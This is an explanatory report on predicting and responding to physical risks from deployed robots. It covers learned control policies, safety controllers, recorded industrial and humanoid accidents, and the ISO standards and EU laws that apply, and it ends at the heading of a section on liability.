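# Predicting and responding to risks from deployed robots

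## What an intelligent robot is and how its risks are described

An intelligent robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own physical actions, at least partly through learned software, which gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Such robots carry boxes in warehouses, sort parts in factories, clean floors in shops and drive passengers through cities. They weigh from a few kilograms to a couple of tonnes, and they can strike, crush or fall on the people around them. The companies that build robots, the companies that use them and the authorities that oversee both share the job of predicting this harm and responding when it happens or nearly happens.

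Robots are much older than learned software, and the official counts do not separate robots that use it from those that don't. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot. *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) gives that definition as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". It covers both an arm that repeats one welding path for ten years and an arm that picks unfamiliar objects out of a bin. Factories had 5 million of these robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and IFR forecasts 655,000 installations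 for 2026.

Most robots for work outside manufacturing are classed as service robots. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, as well as 34.2 million consumer robots. Full-size humanoids, which IFR defines as taller than 140 cm, accounted for about 7,000 sales, and many of them still need a person to steer them remotely. These figures are best read as a minimum, because they cover a sample of 238 suppliers and IFR does not extrapolate them to the whole industry.

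### From camera to motor

A two-legged robot might be instructed to move a box from a shelf to a conveyor. It uses cameras to view the aisle and sensors in its joints to measure the position of each limb. Some robots can also sense touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid whose fingertips detect a force as small as three grams.

These readings go to the learned policy, a trained model that turns them into movements, often following a spoken or written instruction. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a language instruction and output robot actions. Developers start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web and train it further on robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes such a policy as π(A_t | o_t). The observation at time t, o_t, consists of the images, the instruction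 and the state of the robot's own body. A_t is a short run of future actions, which engineers call a chunk, and π gives the probability of each possible chunk given that observation. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Chunks affect safety because the robot carries them out based on an outdated picture of its surroundings. Large models compute only a few times a second, but smooth movement takes tens of commands a second, so the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. If the model updates its plan four times a second, a robot walking at 1 m/s travels 25 cm between plans.

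Many developers therefore use a slow model to reason about the task and a fast one to move the body. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives examples from several companies. Figure's humanoid has three learned layers. The top layer interprets the scene and sets goals, the middle one produces target positions for every joint 200 times a second, and the bottom one handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid instead uses a single policy that turns images, body-sensor readings and language prompts into whole-body actions 30 times a second.

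The last step is motor control, which compares where each joint is with where it should be and adjusts the motor to close the gap. In older robots, programmers wrote this part too, along with the code for balance. Figure has trained a network to do much of this work. The network has 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of C++.

The safety controller is certified hardware and software, separate from this chain and simpler, that can override the learned policy. It carries out safety functions, such as stopping when a person comes too close, whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. In the Digit humanoid, made by the American company Agility Robotics, the safety controller is a small onboard industrial computer that steps in when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Digit's safety functions meet performance level d, the second highest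 of five grades of reliability, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company first used an external controller, but Digit would fall if communication between the two broke down, which created a new risk of injury.

### Why nobody can check a learned policy line by line

A programmer can write a rule that stops a robot when its scanner measures less than half a metre to the nearest object. An inspector can find that line, check that nothing else in the program overrides it, and know what the robot will do at 49 cm. Long programs, such as one with 109,504 lines of C++, are also hard to audit, but each line has a meaning that an inspector can check. The parameters of a neural network can't be checked individually in this way. If a network controls the robot, the stopping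 distance, if there is a fixed one, depends on millions or billions of parameters acting together, and it may change with the lighting or the colour of a worker's jacket.

Mathematical proof would be the obvious substitute. A verification tool asks whether there is any input x, within some set of conditions P, for which the network N gives a forbidden output Q:

∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

If the tool shows that no such x exists, the network behaves correctly under those conditions. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, explain why this fails for large policies. The problem is NP-complete, so in practice the computing time can increase very rapidly as the network grows, and today's tools can handle only networks far smaller than a modern robot policy. The size of the inputs adds to the difficulty, since one colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size,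 consists of about 150,000 numbers.

Showing by testing that a robot almost never fails takes an impractical number of trials, and a failure may occur only in a situation that nobody tried. Kadam and Parsa, for example, review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

Corsi and colleagues respond by verifying only the small network that chooses the robot's movements. A large model interprets the picture and the instruction, then outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, receives this list along with readings from simple safety sensors, such as 11 laser distance measurements. The verification covers every list the large model could send, so the result holds even when the large model misinterprets the scene. Where the verification tool cannot certify the small network,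 a filter checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

This combination produced no safety violations in three simulated settings, although the certificate holds only with a stated probability. The rules in those trials concerned obstacles and boundaries, and none of the robots had to balance on two legs. Keeping a loaded humanoid upright would be much harder to express in 11 distances. Conventional safety controllers use a similar but cruder approach, in which engineers leave the policy unproved and rely for safety on a part that is simple enough to inspect.

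### What different robots can do to a person

A conventional industrial arm can move faster and lift more than any person, and a blow from one can kill. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, describes such an arm as working in a guarded cell, which protects people by keeping them away from it. Anyone who goes inside the guard, perhaps to clear a jam, is in danger.

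Collaborative robot arms share space with workers. They must try to avoid contact, and they must limit the force of any contact that does occur so that it is unlikely to injure anyone. The risk of injury also depends on what the arm is holding, because a force that is harmless from a padded gripper could injure someone if the arm is holding a knife.

The hazard moves with a wheeled mobile robot, which can run into someone, roll over a foot or pin a leg against a rack. Its major advantage is that on a level floor it can brake, lose power and stay where it is.

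A two-legged robot is dynamically stable, meaning that it needs continuous active control to stay upright and may fall if it loses power. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and they warn that after a serious failure it may tumble or slump and trap whatever is underneath. It can therefore injure a person it was not touching or even approaching. Humanoids on a wheeled base do not have this problem to the same degree, because the risk comes from balancing on two legs rather than from the human shape.

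Driverless cars have far more kinetic energy than any of these. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 190,000 joules, compared with 30 for a 60 kg robot at walking pace. The car also has passengers inside and traffic around it, so stopping suddenly in a live lane may cause another collision.

### An example warehouse

A hypothetical warehouse has 100 two-legged robots. Each weighs 60 kg, carries boxes at 1 m/s and works 16 hours a day in aisles it shares with human workers. Together the robots work 1,600 hours a day, or 584,000 hours a year if they run every day.

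The warehouse is invented, but its scale is plausible. GXO, a logistics company, plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). At a GXO site in Georgia, Agility's humanoid Digit lifts plastic totes from mobile robots onto conveyors and has moved more than 100,000, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reported. The shared aisles are the least typical feature. In September 2026, Agility unveiled a model for work close to people, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported. Before then, the company had kept every humanoid it deployed behind physical barriers.

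A two-legged robot can fall on someone, which is probably a greater danger than walking into them. A 60 kg robot walking at 1 m/s has a kinetic energy of ½mv², or ½ × 60 × 1² = 30 joules, excluding the box. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases mgh, or 60 × 9.8 × 0.8, which is about 470 joules. Energy is a crude guide to injury, because injury also depends heavily on which part of the body the robot hits and whether the person can get out of the way.

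### The vocabulary of risk

Safety engineers would describe that danger using words with narrower meanings than they have in everyday speech. The robot that can fall is a hazard, a possible source of harm. The harm is the injury, such as a broken ankle. Exposure is how often and how long people are within reach of the hazard. Risk is the severity of a harm combined with its probability.

Suppose each robot falls once in 1,000 hours of work and a worker is within reach of any given robot 1% of the time. (Both numbers are made up.) The fleet then has 1.6 falls a day, of which 0.016 happen within reach of a worker. If we pessimistically assume that each of those breaks a bone, the warehouse can expect about one broken bone every two months.

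Suppose the managers reroute the robots so that workers are within reach only 0.1% of the time. The expected interval between injuries grows to about twenty months. The risk that remains after protective measures are in place is called the residual risk. The hazard has not changed, because the robots still fall as often as before.

The multiplication is valid only if a robot is equally likely to fall whether or not people are nearby, which may not be the case. If robots tend to lose their balance while swerving around someone, falls will be more common near workers, and the true risk will be higher than the calculated risk.

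A near miss is an event that could have caused injury but did not, such as a fall in an aisle that a worker left a few seconds earlier. Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. Under the first set of numbers, there are about 100 falls in the warehouse for every broken bone, so a manager who records falls can spot a problem within days instead of the months it may take when waiting for injuries.

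### Before use, within seconds, over months

Work on these risks happens on three time scales. The first is the period before use, when the company lists hazards, estimates how often the robots will fail, limits their speed and tests them. Changes are cheap at this stage. For example, moving a walking route on a floor plan costs much less than moving it after an accident. But prediction before use always misses some risks, because nobody can prove a large learned policy safe and tests cover only some of the situations it will meet.

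Once the robots are working, the time available to respond shrinks to seconds or less. If a worker steps out of a side aisle one metre ahead of a robot, the robot reaches the worker in one second. No supervisor watching 100 machines can react that quickly, so the reaction has to be automatic. A runtime monitor, software that watches a working robot and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, may give some warning. If the robot crosses a limit, its safety system triggers a protective stop, and a person nearby can also press the emergency stop. Either way, the robot has to reach a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold without endangering anyone. Standing upright with the power off is not a safe state for a two-legged robot, because it can fall.

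After an injury or a serious near miss, the response takes hours to months. Staff help the injured person and make the area safe, then investigators preserve the data and look for the cause. They also have to check whether the other 99 robots have the same fault. A worn joint may affect only one machine, but if the whole fleet runs the same learned policy, a fault in that policy is present in every robot. The company may then have to slow the fleet or withdraw it while engineers prepare a correction. Engineers need to test a retrained policy before deploying it, because training that removes one fault can introduce another.

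## What recorded accidents show

Before the example warehouse's first robot arrives, its managers can learn from robot accidents at other workplaces. Robots have been killing and injuring workers for nearly fifty years, often in much the same way. A situation that has killed people in several factories will probably be dangerous in the next one too, so studying accident records is an easy first step in predicting risks. The records are more useful for learning how accidents happen than for estimating how often they happen.

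### Deaths behind the fence

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, is the first person known to have died in a robot accident. The plant kept parts on tall racks, and one-ton robotic vehicles with arms fetched them. On 25 January 1979 the inventory system had a fault, so Williams had to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a rack while the vehicles were still running, and the arm of one crushed him from behind. Half an hour passed before anyone found him (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). In 1983 a jury concluded that there were too few safety measures to prevent such an accident and awarded his estate $10 million.

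Many factories rely on a fence with an interlock, a switch that cuts the robot's power when someone opens the gate. This protects only people who enter through the gate. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, jumped over the fence and accidentally started the arm he was trying to fix. His colleagues didn't know how to switch it off. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from CDC, the US public health agency, describes an American die-cast operator who entered a robot's working area in July 1984 despite its safety rail and interlocked gate. Posch adds that he had crossed the rail to clean up scrap metal, and that the back end of the robot crushed him. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

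Some later victims were inside the fence to do repairs when the robot restarted. In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama, and Regina Elsea, 20, entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, announced 23 violations, including a lack of procedures to keep machinery from starting up during maintenance (Claims Journal, *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman*, 2016).

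The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, gives OSHA's account of a fatal accident in March 2018 that followed a deliberate restart. A 63-year-old worker had adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart the equipment to check that the problem was gone. Three robots ran through two cycles without trouble. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture for holding parts, where a probe pierced the skull.

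Interlocks have failed to protect people who were already inside. A gate switch detects whether the gate is open, but not whether someone is still behind it. In February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser went into the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robot's arm ruptured his intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. In December 2024, an 18-year-old entered an enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. A coworker who didn't know he was there then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the 18-year-old, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*.

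The usual remedy is lockout, in which the worker switches off the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody can turn the machine on again until the worker comes out. Lockout would probably have saved Elsea and the 18-year-old. It wouldn't have suited the job in March 2018, because the worker needed to see the robots move. For tests like that, everyone can watch from outside a closed gate. If someone has to be inside, they can hold a switch that allows only slow movement and stops the robot when they let go.

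### What the counts add

Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths over 26 years in the national census of fatal work injuries (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). At least 24 (58.5%) happened during maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance for 17 of the 24, and in 12 of those the job was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

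The true share of cases involving maintenance is probably higher, because many of the descriptions were short. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones, which have fuller descriptions. Layne therefore treats the overall figure as a lower bound.

South Korean data show a similar pattern for injuries. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 robot accidents from 2009 to 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but even these involved what they call abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the machine. A safety plan that covers only normal production would miss most of these accidents.

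Lee and colleagues trace 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour and want risk assessments to cover the operator's psychology and personal traits. That may help, but the label "unsafe behaviour" can be misleading. Someone who reaches into a running machine to clear a jam may be under pressure to keep the line moving. A machine that jams less often, or that workers can clear from outside, would prevent the same injury without relying on workers to be more careful.

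Most robot injuries are much less serious than these. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved seven days or fewer off work. One was for a death, and six were for permanent total disability, which made up about half of the total cost. The category is broad, though, and about a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a back strain from lifting robot parts.

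Stationary and mobile robots tend to cause different injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the main injuries were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in fractures of the legs and feet.

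Nearly all of this evidence concerns older industrial robots, most of them bolted to the floor, so it can't show how often a learned policy will make a dangerous mistake. The maintenance problem probably applies to robots with learned software too, since they also jam, fall over and get dirty sensors.

The accident most similar to the warehouse example is a death in December 2015. The Washington State FACE Program's *Automation/Robot Fatality Narrative* (2018) reports that a laser-guided forklift crushed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant, where plastic torn from pallet wrapping often blocked the vehicles' sensors. The coordinator was trying to remove debris from the forklift when it started moving again, Layne reports. At the made-up rate of 1.6 falls a day, staff in the example warehouse would have to approach a fallen robot about 11 times a week, and each time they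 would need to be sure that it wouldn't try to get up.

### Humanoids at shows and in tests

Factories and warehouses have mostly kept humanoids behind barriers, so most publicly known injuries involve humanoids used for entertainment. The evidence about these injuries is weaker than the evidence about driverless-car accidents. Investigators of accidents such as those involving the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and the Cruise car that dragged one in 2023 could use data the cars had recorded. The evidence about a humanoid accident is usually a video, a news report and perhaps a statement from someone with an interest in the matter.

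The best-documented injury happened on 12 November 2025 in Xiangyang, in the Chinese province of Hubei, and became news in August 2026. A humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting a science museum with her kindergarten. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. A museum official said that the robot was in a training and rehearsal phase, and that its operator misjudged the safe distance and made an error at the controls, according to Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), in *湖北一5岁女童看表演被机器人踢掉4颗门牙* (2026).

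A robot at a show kicked a five-year-old girl and knocked out four of her teeth, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (China Newsweek, 中国新闻周刊, 2026). The company running the show confirmed to the magazine that the robot came from Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer. There was no barrier, warning line or attendant. The girl's family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records but did not receive them.

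In June 2026, a humanoid robot at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show. China Newsweek reports that many children were watching from close by, with no solid barrier. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy had leaned in while the robot, a Unitree G1, was doing a spinning kick. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), a mostly humorous article, reports that engineers said the robot was working as intended. If the engineers were right, the kick was part of the show and the robot didn't react to the boy.

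Reports agree that he escaped serious injury, but the force of the kick is uncertain, and neither of the reported figures is a measurement of it. Lim puts the force at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. Prada gives the torque of the robot's joints, a different quantity, as more than 100 newton metres. One figure may be a garbled version of the other.

It is harder to establish what happened when a robot hit a child in March 2026. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi*, a machine-written summary of news reports, says that a robot dancing in a shopping mall failed to detect the child, struck the child in the face and continued its routine. Lim describes a G1 that injured a child with a swinging arm that month, but at a festival in Shanxi, a different province. These are probably two accounts of the same event. The magazine Complex reported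 concern that the boy could have been injured, which suggests that he wasn't. It seems fairly certain only that a robot's arm hit a child during a dance.

In February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 m tall apparently departed from its program at a shopping centre in Chengdu. It left its planned path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly person in the front row, who was bruised. China Newsweek gives no cause for the change of direction, but reports that there was no physical barrier around the performance area.

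In April 2026 a humanoid robot at a university sports event in Xi'an turned towards a student during a dance and pulled her into a hug. Staff separated them, and she was unhurt. The university denied having planned the hug. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company that supplied the robot suggested drones at the event might have interfered with its signals. Some people online wondered whether the robot had become aware. Gao Huan, a laboratory deputy director at Chongqing Normal University, rejected that idea and thought the cause was more likely a fault in motion control, an error in carrying out commands or too few backup safety measures on site. The video doesn't show whether a radio signal, a software fault or an operator was responsible.

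During a laboratory test in 2025, a Unitree H1 hanging from a small crane began to thrash and brought the crane down, narrowly missing the technicians. This account comes from the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, another machine-written summary. The cause is not established, but the balance software may have depended on contact with the floor. With the robot's feet in the air, the software's corrections would have had no effect, and it might have responded with larger and larger ones.

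Robots can also be difficult to stop. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) describes a September 2026 video of the kick. The article mentions no other way to stop the robot, and if there was none, the kick left the engineer unable to stop it. A month earlier, a humanoid at a Beijing exhibition rolled around on the floor while staff struggled to reboot it, according to Govorit Moskva's (Говорит Москва) *В Пекине на выставке робот-гуманоид устроил истерику*. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that in October, Unitree's new H2-X failed a side flip and lost part of a leg. None of these reports mentions an injury, but each robot could have hurt someone nearby.

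### Causes and missing protections

Most of these cases fall under one of five causes. The last column of the table lists measures that might have prevented the accidents. These are judgements made with hindsight.

| Cause | Cases | What might have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Person in an unexpected place | Williams, 1979; Urada, 1981; die-cast operator, 1984; test restart, 2018 | Power off before anyone enters; for tests, everyone outside a closed gate |
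| Unexpected restart | Forklift, 2015; Elsea, 2016; sensor cleaning, 2024; probably laser repair, 2019 | Lockout; a reset that works only after someone has checked that the area is empty |
| Missing detection | Xiangyang, 2025; Shaanxi and Urumqi, 2026 | A barrier beyond the reach of the robot's limbs; sensors that can interrupt the routine |
| Loss of control | H1 test, 2025; Chengdu, 2026 | A clear space around the robot; a stop that does not depend on the main software |
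| Interference (unconfirmed) | Xi'an, 2026 | A protective stop when the signal fails or makes no sense |

Some cases could go in more than one row. The Xiangyang kick began with an operator's mistake, but the mistake caused an injury because a child was within reach and nothing interrupted the kick. The worker in the 2018 test had asked for the restart, so the unexpected part was the step into the robot's area.

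Ticong reports that Gao considered it more important to ask why the Xi'an robot could still touch someone after it began to behave abnormally. That question is useful for every accident in the table, because some protections work whatever the cause. A solid barrier would probably have protected the spectators in Chengdu, Urumqi and Xiangyang, even though one robot left its path, another apparently followed its program and the third robot's operator made a mistake.

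Robot shows in China have no common standard for protecting spectators. The operations manager of one amusement park told China Newsweek that organisers usually keep the robot on a stage or put up tape and post an attendant, but that these measures are voluntary. His park forbids large, fast movements while a robot interacts with children, and staff clear the crowd before any big move.

The example warehouse's shared aisles can't have barriers, so the robots there have to detect people and keep their speed and force low enough that a missed detection is unlikely to cause serious harm. A robot that carries boxes well but doesn't react to people would have the same weakness as the dancing robots.

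### What is missing from the record

Databases built on press reports repeat the errors in those reports and can add their own. The supplier of the Xi'an robot called drone interference a possible cause, but OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* states it as the cause. For Xiangyang, OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* attributes the injury partly to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior" and omits the operator's error. Anyone who classified incidents by cause from these summaries alone would get both wrong, or at least be more certain than the evidence allows. News of the Xiangyang injury also came nine months late, so a database could record it under the wrong year. The summaries are useful for finding cases, but readers still have to trace each one to a news report or an official document.

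Official data have different gaps. The US census of fatal injuries had no separate code for robots, so Layne had to search by keyword and thinks he probably missed some deaths. Keyword searches also return irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes. The severe injury reports that Sanders and colleagues used come from employers and cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. The Ohio claims often lack details that a safety engineer would want to know first. In 55% of cases, Suresh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they couldn't tell whether it had power.

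Accident records contain almost no near misses. The H1 test became public because there was footage of it, and funny or alarming videos are more likely to spread. A robot that falls in an empty aisle at night produces no video or injury claim. An outside database would miss nearly all the falls in the example warehouse and contain, at best, the few that broke someone's bone.

The most serious gap is the lack of operating hours. An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the time during which they could have happened, and the studies above give only the number of accidents. Maintenance accounted for 58.5% of the deaths Layne found, but the census does not record how long workers spent on it. An hour of maintenance was about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work if maintenance took up 5% of the hours people spent near robots, but only 1.4 times as deadly if it took up half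 of them.

The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards contributed. The number of robots probably grew over those years, in which case the injury rate fell even faster, but the claims don't show how many robots were in use or how many hours they worked. IFR's figure of 5 million factory robots wouldn't fill the gap, because an arm that runs around the clock and one that runs for an hour a day each count as one robot.

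The few known injuries involving humanoids are not enough to calculate an injury rate, because there is no public total of the hours the robots have worked or the people who have stood near them. The example warehouse can avoid this problem by logging each robot's working hours from the first day, along with every fall and unexpected stop. Five near misses in 584,000 hours would be a tenth of the rate of five in 58,400, although the two lists of incidents might look identical.

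## Which rules and institutions apply

The managers of the example warehouse need to find out which rules apply before they order any robots. There is no general robot law. The rules depend on the country, the type of robot, whether the public can enter the building, and the company's role, because a manufacturer has different duties from a customer.

Managers can start with product law, which governs what a manufacturer may sell, and then look for laws that protect the people nearby, who may be workers, consumers or road users. Next, they can look for technical standards that explain how to comply. They should check the scope and date of each standard, because several cited for humanoids are still drafts. The rules can differ even within one country. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms that the EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply in Belfast but not in Glasgow, because Northern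 Ireland follows some EU product law under the Windsor Framework.

### Laws and standards

A law binds everyone within its scope, and public authorities enforce it with fines, bans or prosecutions. A standard is a technical document that companies can choose to follow, unless a law or contract obliges them to. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together experts from national standards bodies to write standards. It then sells the text, charging 227 Swiss francs for Part 2 of its industrial robot standard (ISO, 2025). ISO does not certify robots or punish anyone who ignores its standards.

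Many of the experts work for robot companies. The convenor of the ISO working group on industrial robots works for Universal Robots, which makes collaborative arms, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Manufacturers often know best how their machines fail, but they benefit from rules that suit their products.

Some laws rely on standards. EU machinery law sets broad requirements, for example that a machine must not start unexpectedly, and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. If the European Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes a harmonised standard. As the Commission explains in its request for machinery standards, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that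 the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer can use another method, but must then show that the machine meets those requirements.

The UK government (2026) warns in a notice about Britain's similar system that standards on basic principles, such as ISO 12100 on risk assessment, do not give a full presumption of conformity by themselves.

For most machines sold in the EU, the manufacturer assesses its own design, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The law requires an independent assessment for only a few categories. A manufacturer can also pay a testing company such as TÜV SÜD for a certificate, which may reassure customers but is not government approval. Once the machine is in use, labour inspectors check how the employer uses it, and market surveillance authorities can act against the manufacturer if the machine is unsafe.

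### Three international standards

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine, since an arm can't do much until someone adds a gripper and installs it. Part 2 is more useful to a deployer because it covers the installed application, including its operation and maintenance.

Part 2 now has more than 250 pages, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The old edition required performance level d for nearly every safety function. The new one gives each function a default level, such as c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop, and designers can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Part 1 also has a new class, with lighter requirements, for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. ISO excludes consumer products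 and service robots in places open to the public from these standards.

Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers only personal care robots. According to ISO, a revision extends the standard to service robots in commercial use, but not to industrial or medical robots. An earlier draft had no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people (ISO, 2024). The revision reached the final approval stage on 24 July 2025, but ISO still listed it as unpublished in June 2026, so a deployer should check its current status before relying on either edition.

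ISO 25785-1 is the standard most relevant to the example warehouse. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. According to ISO, it was a committee draft in June 2026, so it still had to pass a vote by all the national bodies and probably another on the final text. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace.

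The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control. It therefore does not cover a humanoid that a remote operator steers all the time, even though that robot is as heavy as an autonomous one and can fall as hard.

### A two-legged robot in a shop

If a supermarket borrows one of the 100 robots to restock its shelves during opening hours, neither ISO 10218 nor the draft of ISO 25785-1 applies, because customers can walk up to the robot. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 probably does not apply either, because it is limited to personal care robots. Its revision would cover commercial service robots and their physical contact with people, but it is not specialised for machines that fall when they lose power. ISO 25785-1 is meant for such machines, but not where the public can approach them.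 Even when ISO has finished both drafts, the supermarket will have no standard written specifically for this type of robot in a shop open to customers.

Another ISO project, ISO 25874, is unlikely to close this gap soon. It would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but ISO lists it as a working draft, an earlier stage than a committee draft. It also excludes service robots that ISO 13482 covers.

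The supermarket could run the robot only at night, when the doors are locked and only trained staff are inside. The shop would then probably count as a workplace closed to the public. If the robot has to work during the day, the manufacturer could follow the revision of ISO 13482, borrow the fall protections from the draft of ISO 25785-1 and record why the combination is safe enough. The law still applies when there is no suitable standard, but the manufacturer will find it harder to demonstrate compliance.

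### European safety law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers and dealers can still sell machines that were on the EU market before that date, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The date applies to each individual machine, not to the model. If the manufacturer supplies 40 of the example warehouse's robots before 20 January and 60 afterwards, the first 40 will fall under the Directive and the other 60 under the Regulation.

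The change also creates a problem for standards. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) made the new ISO 10218 a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, but only under the old directive, and it abolishes that directive's list of harmonised standards on 20 January 2027. The European Commission does not appear to have published a list for the new regulation yet. Until it does, manufacturers can follow ISO 10218 as good engineering practice, but doing so will not give them a presumption of conformity with the new regulation.

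The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as evaluating workers, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier date could apply to the warehouse if the robots' software also rates how quickly human workers do their jobs.

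The same regulation removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation could apply for about 18 months before they do. They will reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that this change in principle spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

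Those requirements may not apply to some humanoids. The high-risk category generally covers AI in a product only if the product already needs an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* identifies the treatment of such systems as the crucial point. A humanoid might need the assessment if it relies on a neural network to detect people, but might not if it moves using a learned policy and relies on a conventional safety controller to stop. It is unclear whether a network that has stopped learning counts as self-evolving.

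The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers not to wait for harmonised standards. Manufacturers still have to assess risks using current technical standards, and they should consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

Home robots can fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances that EU electrical or radio equipment law already covers. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is a likely example. The AI Act still applies directly to its AI. If that AI counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, the Act's duties for high-risk AI start on 2 August 2028.

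### Who pays for an injury in Europe

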